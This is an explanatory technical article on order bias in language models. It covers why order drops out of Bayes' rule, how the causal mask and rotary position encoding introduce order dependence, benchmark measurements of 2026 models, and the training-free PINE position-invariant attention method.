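# Reducing order bias in language models: position-invariant attention, averaging over permuted inputs, and training on permuted evidence

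## What is order bias, and when should the order of evidence not matter?

Order bias is a change in a language model's answer that comes only from reordering inputs whose order carries no information. Much of the literature calls it position bias. In an example from *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), a model is asked about an actress's film role and given the same evidence in three different orders. It gives three different answers, only one of them correct. Order bias matters most when software sets the order and the person asking never sees it, such as when a search system ranks the documents a model reads.

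Researchers have tried several ways to reduce order bias. Some change the part of the model that handles order, so that order cannot matter. Others keep the architecture and average the model's answers over several orders, train it on shuffled copies of the same evidence, or fine-tune it on conversations in which the facts arrive over several turns. Judging any of these methods requires knowing whether and how the answer should change when the evidence is reordered, which follows from probability theory.

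### Why order drops out of Bayes' rule

Take a hypothesis $H$ and pieces of evidence $e_1,\dots,e_n$. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads

$$\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\neg H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(e_1,\dots,e_n\mid H)}{P(e_1,\dots,e_n\mid \neg H)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false. Evidence is exchangeable when its order is irrelevant to the correct conclusion. The term comes from statistics, where a sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability is the same in every order. If that holds both under $H$ and under its negation, reordering the evidence doesn't change the likelihood ratio, so it doesn't change the conclusion either. If the pieces are also independent of each other given $H$ and given its negation, the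 likelihood ratio splits into one ratio per piece, and the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by all of these ratios.

Suppose we want to know whether a well is contaminated. The prior odds are even, and three independent samples have likelihood ratios of 4, 0.5 and 3. The second sample is evidence against contamination, and the other two are evidence for it. The product of the ratios is 6, so the odds of contamination are 6 to 1 and the probability is 6/7, or 0.857. The samples can be read in six different orders, and the probability is 0.857 in all of them.

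Suppose an updater overweights the first piece of evidence it reads by raising its likelihood ratio to the power 1.5, but treats the rest correctly. If the ratio of 4 comes first, the odds become 8 × 0.5 × 3 = 12 to 1. The table shows the other cases, as well as the results when contamination is initially unlikely, with prior odds of 1 to 5.

| Sample read first | Final odds, even prior | Probability, even prior | Probability, prior odds 1 to 5 |
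|---|---|---|---|
| Any (Bayes' rule) | 6 to 1 | 0.857 | 0.545 |
| Ratio 4 | 12 to 1 | 0.923 | 0.706 |
| Ratio 0.5 | 4.2 to 1 | 0.809 | 0.459 |
| Ratio 3 | 10.4 to 1 | 0.912 | 0.675 |

With an even prior, the updater's verdict is "contaminated" in every order, and the order affects only its confidence. With prior odds of 1 to 5, the same fault changes the verdict when the unfavourable sample comes first, because the probability of contamination then falls below one half.

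A primacy effect is giving too much weight to early evidence, and a recency effect is giving too much to late evidence. Both terms predate language models. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn showed that the order of evidence can produce either effect in people. In Bayesian updating, the order does not affect the final belief.

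Exchangeable pieces of evidence need not be independent, so a reader can be right to update more on the first piece than on the second. Suppose two newspapers reprint the same agency report. Whichever article the reader sees first multiplies the odds by 4, and the other adds nothing. This looks like primacy, but the odds end up multiplied by 4 in either order, so there is no order bias. Detecting order bias requires comparing the final belief across orders, because the size of each update is not enough to establish it.

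In some tasks the order of the evidence carries meaning, so a model may be right to change its answer when the order changes. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) therefore limits its theory of order effects to evidence whose order should not affect the answer.

### How a language model reads a list

A set of facts has no inherent order, but a prompt has to present them in one. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) notes that someone has to arrange the unordered pieces into a sequence before the model can read them, and any one sequence is arbitrary.

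The model receives that sequence as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each of its layers it holds one vector per token, the token's hidden state. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. In simplified form, a layer updates the hidden state $h_i$ of token $i$ as

$$h_i' = h_i+\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ contributes and the weights $a_{ij}$, which sum to one, come from comparing token $i$ with each token $j$. The condition $j\le i$ under the sum is the causal mask, the rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The weights depend on one more ingredient, the position encoding, a signal that tells attention where each token stands. The usual kind is rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors under comparison by an angle that grows with position. A plain sum comes out the same in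 whatever order one lists its terms, so it is through the mask and the position encoding that order gets in.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. At a setting called temperature 0, it picks the most probable token; at higher temperatures, it samples one at random according to adjusted probabilities. To study what the model represents internally before it answers, a researcher can train a probe, a small model that estimates a quantity, such as the probability of contamination, from the hidden states.

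### Answers, probabilities and hidden states

"The model does not depend on order" can therefore mean at least three different things: that the chosen answer stays the same in every order, that the probabilities behind the answer do, or that the hidden states do. Keeping the probabilities the same is more demanding than keeping the answer the same. In the well example, the faulty updater starts from an even prior and never changes its verdict, although its probability ranges from 0.809 to 0.923 depending on the order. If the final token's hidden state is identical in two orders, the probabilities must be identical too, and so must the answer at temperature 0. The reverse does not hold. Different hidden states can lead to the same probabilities, since the final conversion to probabilities may ignore the differences between them. A hidden state might also carry a harmless record of which sample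 came first while the belief that a probe reads from it stays the same.

Reordering the evidence also moves its hidden states, so we need to define what it means for them to stay the same. A function is invariant if reordering its inputs leaves its output unchanged. It is equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its output in the same way, with each item's own value unchanged. In the well example, the evidence from each sample can be expressed in decibans, which statisticians often use for likelihood ratios. A deciban value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so values can be added instead of multiplying the ratios. The three samples are worth 6.0, −3.0 and 4.8 decibans. A procedure that writes each sample's decibans beside it is equivariant, because swapping two samples also swaps their values. The total, 7.8, is invariant. A model would have no order bias at any depth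 if the hidden states of its evidence tokens were equivariant and the hidden state of its final token were invariant.

### How researchers measure it

Most measures use a set of questions, each asked under several permutations, or orderings of the same items. Paruchuri and colleagues report a flip rate. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) defines the other four measures below under different names.

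| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of questions on which the model gives more than one answer across the orders tried |
| Share of identical predictions | Share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in every order, right or wrong |
| Mean accuracy over orders | Share of orders in which the answer is correct, averaged over questions |
| Accuracy required in every order | Share of questions that the model answers correctly in all orders |
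| Distance between answer distributions | How far the answer probabilities in different orders lie from each other or from their mean |

The flip rate is one minus the share of inputs that get the same prediction in every order tested. Testing additional orders can raise the rate but cannot lower it, so a rate over two orders is not comparable to a rate over six.

Distance can be measured in several ways. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) swaps two observations and takes the total variation distance between the predictions before and after, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance is 0.114 between the faulty updater's most and least confident orders. Cheng and colleagues instead sum the absolute differences between each order's distribution and the mean distribution, then average over orders. The updater scores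 about 0.096 on this measure, and its flip rate is zero.

These measures can give very different results, as Cheng and colleagues found when they tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that takes images as well as text. They gave it 191 multiple-choice questions with the options in every possible order. When the model had to answer with a letter, its mean accuracy was 40.3%, but it was right in every order on only 7.3% of the questions. Removing the letters and scoring the content of each option raised the share of questions with the same prediction in every order from 17.3% to 61.3%. The share it got right in every order rose only to 28.3%, so the model was consistently wrong on a third of the questions. Consistency is easy to achieve without correctness, for example by always answering "yes".

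The same work reports an error that can't be explained by the most obvious cause, a bias towards one position that leads the model astray when the right answer moves. Asked which cartoon character appears on a clock, LLaVA correctly chose the second option, "Mickey Mouse". When the three wrong options were rearranged and "Mickey Mouse" stayed second, it answered "Bugs Bunny".

### Order bias in the models of 2026

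Large, recent models also show order bias. In Facet-Probe, the broadest recent check, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 multimodal models (models that read images and text) as served in May 2026 and found that none was invariant to order. They asked each question under six orders and counted a flip if any order changed the answer. The tests reordered five kinds of material, over 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials.

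| Material reordered | Mean of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Evidence passages | 41% | 13% | 24% | 23% |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Sets of images | 24% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Mixed text and images | 50% | 25% | 26% | 24% |

Gemini-Pro 3.1 had the lowest average flip rate, 13.4% over the five kinds of reordering. More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and flip rate. However, the capability estimate comes from the same trials as the flips, so the correlation describes this panel of models and may not generalize. The order of tool descriptions made no reliable difference when the query made clear which tool to use.

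These rates include some answer changes that reordering did not cause, because a commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. To estimate how often this happens, Paruchuri and colleagues sent the evidence in the same order six times. On medical questions with retrieved evidence, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 11% of questions without reordering and 20% with it. For the smaller Gemini-Flash 3, the figures were 15% and 21%. The excess attributable to order was therefore 9 percentage points for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 6 for Gemini-Flash 3.

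That control at temperature 0 covers only the two Gemini models. For the other commercial systems, Paruchuri and colleagues ran a weaker check. They asked three times in each order and kept the majority answer, which changed the flip rate by at most 4 points. The open models ran locally and always took the most probable token, which leaves much less room for chance, and they had most of the highest flip rates. It seems safe to conclude that order bias is real across the panel, but it is not known how much of a given flip rate, such as ChatGPT 5.5's 23% on evidence passages, is due to order.

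Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They moved the correct option, or the one document that held the answer, through several positions and measured the gap in overall accuracy between the best and worst positions. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the gap reached 56.9 percentage points in one multiple-choice setting. For GPT-5.2, with documents in four languages, it averaged 2.2 points. They describe models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering as "nearly immune". On Chinese multiple-choice questions, however, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points.

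The two studies conflict less than it appears, because a model's answers can flip between orders without changing its overall accuracy. If a model gets one question right only in the first order and another right only in the second, its accuracy is 50% in both orders. The accuracy gap is zero, yet the model has flipped on every question. Large models may well have lost most of their systematic preference for certain positions while their answers to individual questions still depend on the order. Reasoning doesn't remove that dependence. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the commercial models with reasoning switched on, and when they raised Gemini-Pro's reasoning allowance from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000 on hard medical questions, flips fell from 41% to 28%.

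Both studies score answers, whereas *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability that a model assigns to a biological hypothesis after reading a list of experimental results. Each list contains one compelling result in favour of the hypothesis, at position 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the same nine neutral results in the same order. The statistic is the model's belief when the compelling result comes first minus its mean belief when that result comes later, in decibans, so primacy gives a positive value. The faulty updater from the well example would score +3.0 if given a result with a ratio of 4 among neutral ones.

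| Model | First-position bias (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

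Ibis0 is the group's own set of models, trained from the open model Qwen3 to state accurate probabilities. The effects are small. A bias of +1.01 decibans multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.56. Claude Opus 5 has a slight bias the other way, towards later evidence. For GPT-5.6-sol the interval includes zero, but this doesn't establish that the model is invariant to order. The statistic is a signed average over 768 cases, so upward shifts in some can cancel downward shifts in others, which is much the same problem as with the accuracy gap. It also compares the first position only with the average of the later ones, so it can hide differences among those later positions. In Ibis0 without reasoning, for example, the last position raised the belief about as much as the first.

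The size of such an effect also depends on the prompt's wording. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested the open-weight model Gemma 4 on ten variants of a task and found primacy in all ten, but the effect was five times as large in one variant as in another.

Order bias may not go away as models get better at their tasks. The Ibis0 classifier, in the top row of the table, uses a small output layer to compute its probability directly from the final token's hidden state instead of stating it in words. It had the best Brier score (the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the actual outcome) of all the models that Igoe and colleagues tested, but also the largest first-position bias.

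## Where in a transformer does the order of evidence take effect?

Reordering the evidence changes each token's position and the set of tokens it can attend to within an attention layer. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces order bias to the position encoding, which causes the first change, and the causal mask, which causes the second. Every other part of a transformer processes tokens one at a time, so it has no access to their order.

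### What a new order changes in one layer

Suppose a prompt lists the three well samples, A, B and C, and then asks whether the well is contaminated. For simplicity, each sample is one token, and so is the question.

| Token | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Sample A | Position 1, attends to A | Position 3, attends to C, B, A |
| Sample B | Position 2, attends to A, B | Position 2, attends to C, B |
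| Sample C | Position 3, attends to A, B, C | Position 1, attends to C |
| Question | Position 4, attends to everything | Position 4, attends to everything |

Sample B keeps its position, but it can attend to A in the first order and to C in the second. The question can attend to all three samples in both orders, and only their distances from it change. Sample A is three places before the question in the first order and one place before it in the second.

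Distance matters because of how attention computes its weights. Token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, token $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, and the layer scores the pair by their dot product. RoPE first rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. Rotating both vectors by the same angle would leave the dot product unchanged, so the score $s_{ij}$ depends on the two positions only through their difference:

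$$s_{ij}=(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)=q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(s_{il})}.$$

Here $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$, and the second formula turns scores into attention weights. Suppose the query and key are two-dimensional unit vectors that point the same way, and RoPE rotates them by half a radian per position. The score is then 0.88 for a token one place back and 0.07 for a token three places back. So moving sample A from the end of the list to the start lowers its score, although its content is the same. Real attention heads combine many such pairs of dimensions, each rotating at its own speed, so the effect of distance is less regular. The causal mask limits the sum to $l\le i$.

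The other components process each token separately. The query, key and value projections multiply every hidden state by the same matrices. Normalisation rescales each hidden state using only its own entries, and the feed-forward network applies the same function to every token. All of these steps are therefore equivariant, so they cannot create a difference between orderings, though they can enlarge one that attention has introduced.

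Attention itself would be equivariant if each item kept its position and its visibility wherever it stood in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues state this condition for whole matrices, but it is easier to read for one pair of tokens. Suppose a new order moves the token at place $i$ to place $\pi(i)$, and let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if the token at place $i$ can attend to the one at place $j$ and 0 if it cannot. With primes for the values in the new order, the condition is

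$$s'_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)}=s_{ij}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m'_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)}=m_{ij}$$

for every pair of tokens. Each token then gives the same weights to the same tokens as before, so its output moves with it unchanged. If positions and mask travel with the items in this way, every layer is equivariant, and a question placed after the evidence ends up with the same hidden state in every order. An ordinary decoder, the type of transformer behind most language models, doesn't meet the condition. Its positions and its mask belong to places in the prompt and not to the items that fill them.

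### The causal mask carries order without any position encoding

Removing the position encoding removes order bias only in a model with one layer, as Irie (2025) explains in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* In that model, the last token takes a weighted sum over the same set of tokens in any order, so its output doesn't change. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a one-layer decoder without position encoding gives the same first answer token however one permutes the query. With two layers, the last token attends to hidden states that already depend on which tokens came before each position, so reordering the tokens can change the output.

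A toy model shows how large the effect can be. It receives the three samples as 6.0, −3.0 and 4.8 decibans, with no position encoding. In each layer, every token replaces its value with the plain average of the samples' values it can attend to. The sample tokens hold running averages after the first layer, and the question token averages those in the second.

| Order of samples | Sample tokens after layer 1 | Question after layer 1 | Question after layer 2 |
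|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, −3.0, 4.8 | 6.0, 1.5, 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| −3.0, 6.0, 4.8 | −3.0, 1.5, 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 4.8, 6.0, −3.0 | 4.8, 5.4, 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

The first sample enters all three running averages, and the last sample enters only one. The three samples have weights of 61%, 28% and 11% in the final result, a strong primacy effect produced by the mask alone. A trained model could learn to compensate by weighting tokens unequally, but equal weighting is plausible. According to Irie, language models trained without position encodings in 2019 had a second layer that attended uniformly to the context.

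Wang and colleagues found signs of the same early preference in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model 20 documents and varied the position of the one that contained the answer. They then repeated the test without attention between documents, but with RoPE still in place. From the two runs, they concluded that the mask generally favours content far from the question, near the start of the list, while RoPE favours content close to the question. The two biases can therefore partly cancel each other.

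The causal mask also gives a model information about token positions. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained a probe that could predict a token's position from the hidden states of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with no position encoding. It proposes that the mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede each one. Unmasked transformers without position encodings should not be able to do this. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) credits the underlying result, that causal attention is not permutation equivariant, to Tsai and colleagues in 2019.

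Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, describe how this happens in models that do use RoPE. RoPE scores depend only on relative distance, but the denominator of $a_{ij}$ sums over every token up to $i$, so it has more terms at later positions. If all scores were equal, each weight would be $1/i$. To measure the effect, Ruscio and colleagues tested how much adding absolute positions to relative distance improved their predictions of attention. They then removed the mask and attributed the remaining effect to position information already in the hidden states.

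In the first five positions, where the effect was largest, the mask's estimated share was 49% in Mistral, 62% in Llama and 80% in Qwen. Averaging the same comparison by layer gives about 34%, 38% and 79%. The split also assumes that the two contributions add up, which Ruscio and colleagues call approximate, so the exact shares are not very reliable. The whole effect was small beyond the first 25 tokens, and prompts usually put instructions before the evidence, so counting tokens probably matters less for order bias than the mechanism in the toy model, where a token's hidden state depends on which items came before it.

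### Tracing order through the layers

Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of order through three open multimodal models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B. They asked questions about images, presenting each question's four answer options without letter labels and in all 24 possible orders. LLaVA received 75 questions and the other two received 93 each. Every option was a single token, which made the options' probabilities easy to compare.

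At seven points in every block (an attention layer with its feed-forward network), they passed the last prompt token's hidden state through the model's own output layer, as if the network ended there. This gave a probability for each option at each depth. The table shows how far those probabilities were from their mean over the 24 orders. The faulty updater scored 0.096 on the same measure.

| Point in the network | LLaVA | Qwen | InternVL |
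|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the first block | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first normalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the first attention layer | 0.0023 | 0.0037 | 0.0068 |
| End of the last block | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The zeros before the first attention layer were inevitable, because the last prompt token is the same in every order and its hidden state contains nothing from the options until that layer. The later growth is more informative. The difference is very small at the first attention output and becomes substantial by the end, with some rises and falls on the way. The size of that growth is only a rough estimate, because the output layer was trained on the last block's output and may decode the first block's inaccurately.

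Cheng and colleagues also isolated the effect of RoPE in the first block. They recomputed the last token's attention there after assigning each option a position based on its content, regardless of where it appeared in the prompt. The variation across orders fell from 0.003 to less than 0.0000001 in LLaVA, from 0.0077 to 0.000007 in InternVL, and to nearly zero in Qwen. This is as expected from Irie's argument, because the last token attends to the same set of tokens in every order, so the mask can't affect it in the first layer. The test doesn't show that RoPE is the main source of variation deeper in the network, because they did not pass the altered result on to later blocks.

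### Fixing positions, visibility or both

To test the whole network, they chose a canonical order of the options for each question, based on content. They then varied two factors in every layer: whether each option's position followed the prompt order or the canonical order, and which of the two orders the mask followed. The results for LLaVA over all 24 orders were as follows.

| Positions | Mask | Same answer in every order | Distance from mean distribution | Mean accuracy | Correct in every order |
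|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt order | Prompt order | 49.3% | 0.16 | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Canonical | Prompt order | 20.0% | 0.29 | 28.7% | 6.7% |
| Prompt order | Canonical | 26.7% | 0.24 | 30.2% | 9.3% |
| Canonical | Canonical | 96.0% | 0.012 | 32.4% | 30.7% |

Fixing only one factor made the model less consistent than fixing neither, while fixing both removed nearly all of the variation. With both fixed, Qwen and InternVL gave the same answer in every order on 94.6% of the questions.

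There are at least two plausible reasons why correcting only the positions or only the mask does harm. First, as Wang and colleagues point out, a token in training attends only to tokens at its own position or earlier. If the positions follow one order and the mask another, an option may have to attend to tokens at later positions, which the model has never encountered. Second, Wang and colleagues observed that the two sources of bias partly cancel, so holding one constant leaves nothing to offset the other. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, there is no clear answer to what fraction of order bias comes from each source, because the effect of changing one depends on the other.

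With both factors fixed, the model in effect reads the options in canonical order however the prompt lists them, so its answers should be identical. The 96% is therefore useful as a check that no other large source of order dependence exists. The accuracy in the last row does not measure the accuracy lost to invariance, because it comes from a single effective order per question, and over 75 questions its gap from the average order may be partly chance.

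The remaining few percent probably come from rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so a sum can differ slightly depending on the order of its terms. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a version of LLaVA where the options shared positions and could not attend to each other. Its answers agreed across all orders on 93.3% of the questions at the usual 16-bit precision and on 100% at 32-bit precision. Computing attention in a fixed order at 16 bits also gave 100%. Neither change helped the unmodified model, where agreement went from 49.3% to 48.0% and 46.7%, respectively. Rounding is therefore a minor source that shows only when the positions and the mask no longer depend on order.

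### Is position encoding the main source?

By contrast, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that order dependence comes from the position encoding, not the transformer architecture. They base this on two experiments on exchangeable data.

In their first experiment, Chlon and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B without retraining it. They gave the model 16 demonstrations whose order carried no information, then had it make a prediction. They tried 16 orders for each of 64 items, under three ways of numbering the tokens.

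| Token positions | Variance across orders | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00511 | 0.616 |
| Restarted within each demonstration | 0.00024 | 0.636 |
| Random offset for each demonstration | 0.00534 | 0.683 |

Restarting the positions cut the variance between orders by a factor of about 21, and so the standard deviation by a factor of about 4.6. Random offsets also disturbed the positions but left the variance almost unchanged, so the reduction seems to come from giving all demonstrations the same positions. Restarting also raised the log loss slightly, and raised it far more in a control task where the first demonstration had a special meaning.

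The causal mask stayed in place throughout, so positions account for most of the order dependence on this task. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that fixing positions alone made matters worse. The discrepancy may come from how positions were assigned. Cheng and colleagues gave each option its own fixed place, so an option early in the prompt could have a position well after those of the options that followed it. Restarting the positions puts all demonstrations in the same range, so the conflict with the mask is never larger than the length of one demonstration. The tasks also differ, and predicting from repeated, similar demonstrations may depend much less on which items the mask lets each token attend to than choosing among four distinct answers does.

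In their second experiment, Chlon and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on random sequences of two symbols. Each model used one of four position encodings or none. Without an encoding, the variance across orders was about $4\times10^{-16}$, which is zero to numerical precision. With any of the four encodings, the variance was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. Chlon and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoding is the source of order dependence.

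That inference depends on whether the small models had a causal mask. Chlon and colleagues don't mention one, and their description implies that there was none. They say the pooled output of these four-layer models is permutation-invariant without a positional encoding. Unmasked transformers have this property by design, but masked ones generally don't. A masked model might learn weights that nearly cancel the effect of order, but it is very unlikely to cancel it to the limit of numerical precision.

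If there was no mask, the position encoding was the only possible source of order dependence in every version of the model. The experiment shows that an encoding is sufficient to create order dependence and that an unmasked transformer without one has none. It doesn't show that the encoding is the source in the language models people use, which have a mask. Training the same small models with a mask and no encoding would test this directly.

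The small models' variance was thousands of times lower than Qwen's, although the two tasks are not directly comparable. A model trained only on exchangeable sequences can apparently come close to ignoring its positional encoding.

### Why a masked decoder cannot put evidence back in order

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified decoder cannot sort the evidence internally and then reason from the sorted list, which would be one way for a model to become insensitive to order.

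Their model receives a shuffled list and a full description of the shuffle. It must restore the original list in the hidden states of consecutive tokens, one item per token. This should be easier than the real problem, where the model would also have to work out the right order. Even so, the theorem states that for any number of layers, any weights, and any shuffle that moves at least one item, there is some list the model fails to restore.

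The proof relies on the fact that, under a causal mask, a token's hidden state cannot depend on any later token, however many layers the model has. Any shuffle that changes the order moves at least one item to a later position, so restoring the list requires moving information about that item to an earlier position. Suppose the correct list is A, B and the input ends with B, A. The restored list needs two consecutive tokens, so A has to appear at the second-to-last token or earlier. But A entered at the last token, and no earlier token can attend to it.

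The simplified model has only attention layers, marks each position with its own coordinate instead of using RoPE, and stores each layer's output beside its input instead of adding the two. These simplifications probably matter less than they seem to. Feed-forward layers don't move information between tokens, so the main step of the proof would still hold if they were added. The more important assumption is that the input contains only the list and the description of the shuffle, in either order, with no spare tokens after them.

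Alur and colleagues give two ways around the result. Without the causal mask, two layers are enough to restore any list. They confirmed this by training models on lists of ten items, each of ten binary digits. The masked model ended with a squared error of about 2.5, the same as guessing 0.5 for every digit, while the unmasked model reached 0.00015. The other solution keeps the mask and adds blank "scratch" tokens after the list, one per item. These tokens can attend to the whole list, and again two layers are enough. The paper proves that suitable weights exist for this second solution, but the training runs compared only masked and unmasked models, so they don't show that training would find those weights.

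Alur and colleagues conjecture that the text a reasoning model writes before it answers may work partly as scratch space of this kind. Paruchuri and colleagues found lower flip rates when they allowed Gemini-Pro more reasoning, which is consistent with this conjecture but also with many other explanations.

The theorem still allows a masked decoder to give answers that don't depend on the order of the evidence. Sorting is sufficient for invariance but not necessary. The question token comes after the evidence, so it can add up the decibans of three samples by attending to all of them. This is why Irie's one-layer model without position encoding has an invariant output.

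The causal mask prevents evidence tokens that share information from having equivariant hidden states. The first item can't attend to later ones, while the last can attend to all the others, so an item's hidden state will generally change with its position. Equivariance requires either that no item attends to another or that every item can attend to every other. Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, lets every item attend to every other without retraining the model.

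## How does training-free position-invariant attention work?

PINE (position-invariant inference) keeps a model's trained weights but changes the position numbers its attention layers use and which tokens can attend to which. The user marks where each document in the prompt begins and ends. A document can be any item whose place in the list should not matter, such as a search result, one of two answers being compared, or a condition in a maths problem.

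### Three documents, step by step

Suppose a prompt consists of a one-token instruction, three lab reports on the well samples, and a one-token question. Reports A and B have two tokens each, and report C has four.

PINE first changes the mask to make attention between reports two-way. Each token in a report can attend to the instruction, all tokens of the other two reports, itself, and the earlier tokens of its own report. Wang and colleagues keep the causal mask inside each document because word order carries meaning there, and without it a model could treat the document as an unordered bag of words. The instruction and the question attend to earlier tokens as usual.

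With two-way attention, report A must attend to B and C even if they come later in the prompt, which never happens in training. PINE therefore places each report last when its tokens supply the queries. The other two reports need positions before it, but taking those positions from the prompt order would bring order bias back.

PINE takes them from the content instead. In each attention head, it computes attention weights without any position encoding and uses them to score how important each document is to each other one. The importance of document $Y$ to document $X$ is

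$$I(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i\in X}\sum_{j\in Y}\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are query and key vectors before RoPE rotates them, $d$ is their length, and $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in $Y$. Dividing by $|Y|$ stops a long document from ranking high just because it has more tokens. In pilot experiments by Wang and colleagues, using plain sums replaced the bias towards certain positions with a bias towards long documents. Taking the highest weight instead of the average usually gave noticeably worse results.

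Suppose the tokens of report A, in one head, put a total weight of 0.6 on report B and 0.8 on report C. Dividing by length gives 0.6/2 = 0.3 for B and 0.8/4 = 0.2 for C, so B is more important to A even though C has more total weight. More important documents go closer to the query, so when A supplies the queries, the order is C, B, A. The instruction has position 1, C gets positions 2 to 5, B gets 6 and 7, and A gets 8 and 9. With made-up scores for the other queries, the full assignment is as follows.

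| Query | Importance scores | Order used | Positions of A | Positions of B | Positions of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | B 0.30, C 0.20 | C, B, A | 8–9 | 6–7 | 2–5 |
| Report B | A 0.20, C 0.25 | A, C, B | 2–3 | 8–9 | 4–7 |
| Report C | A 0.50, B 0.30 | B, A, C | 4–5 | 2–3 | 6–9 |
| Question | A 0.12, B 0.08, C 0.13 | B, A, C | 4–5 | 2–3 | 6–9 |

PINE leaves the tokens in place and changes only the position numbers that RoPE uses for each query-key pair, so the same key can have different positions for different queries. Every token after the documents, including each answer token as the model generates it, gets its own ordering of the documents, and this ordering can differ between heads and layers.

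Important documents are placed close to the query because RoPE gives more weight to nearby content. When Wang and colleagues reversed this order on a question-answering task, accuracy fell. Keeping two-way attention but leaving the documents at their original positions lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, or 1.5 with 20 documents. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the two-way attention mask, but guaranteeing invariance also requires re-sorting the documents.

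### Why the input order drops out

The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, each token's hidden state is its embedding, which depends only on the token itself. Now suppose that the hidden states entering some layer are the same for every order of the documents. Then:

1. The queries, keys and values are the same, because the layer computes them one token at a time.
2. The importance scores are the same, because they depend only on queries and keys without positions.
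3. Each query therefore gets the same ordering and the same position numbers, and the mask lets it attend to the same set of tokens.
4. The attention weights and the weighted sum are then the same as well.
5. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so its output is the same.

That output is the input to the next layer, so by induction the result holds for the whole network. In terms of the earlier condition on attention, the documents now keep the same scores and visibility when they are reordered.

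The theorem shows that the hidden states of each document's tokens are equivariant and that those of all later tokens, which form the question and the answer, are invariant. PINE therefore removes order bias from the hidden states, the probabilities and the chosen answer, which very few remedies can do by construction. The guarantee holds only if every head in every layer uses the modified attention. If a single head in the first layer kept the ordinary mask, its output would depend on the document order and would affect every later layer.

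The theorem doesn't cover the order of words within a document, or moving the question from after the documents to before them. It also assumes that reordering leaves each document's text unchanged. Numbered labels such as "Document [1]" violate this assumption, because the numbers stay in place while the documents move. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) ran PINE on Llama-3.1-8B with 30 documents and moved the one that contained the answer. Accuracy varied by 2.9 points across positions with numbered labels and by 1.1 points without them.

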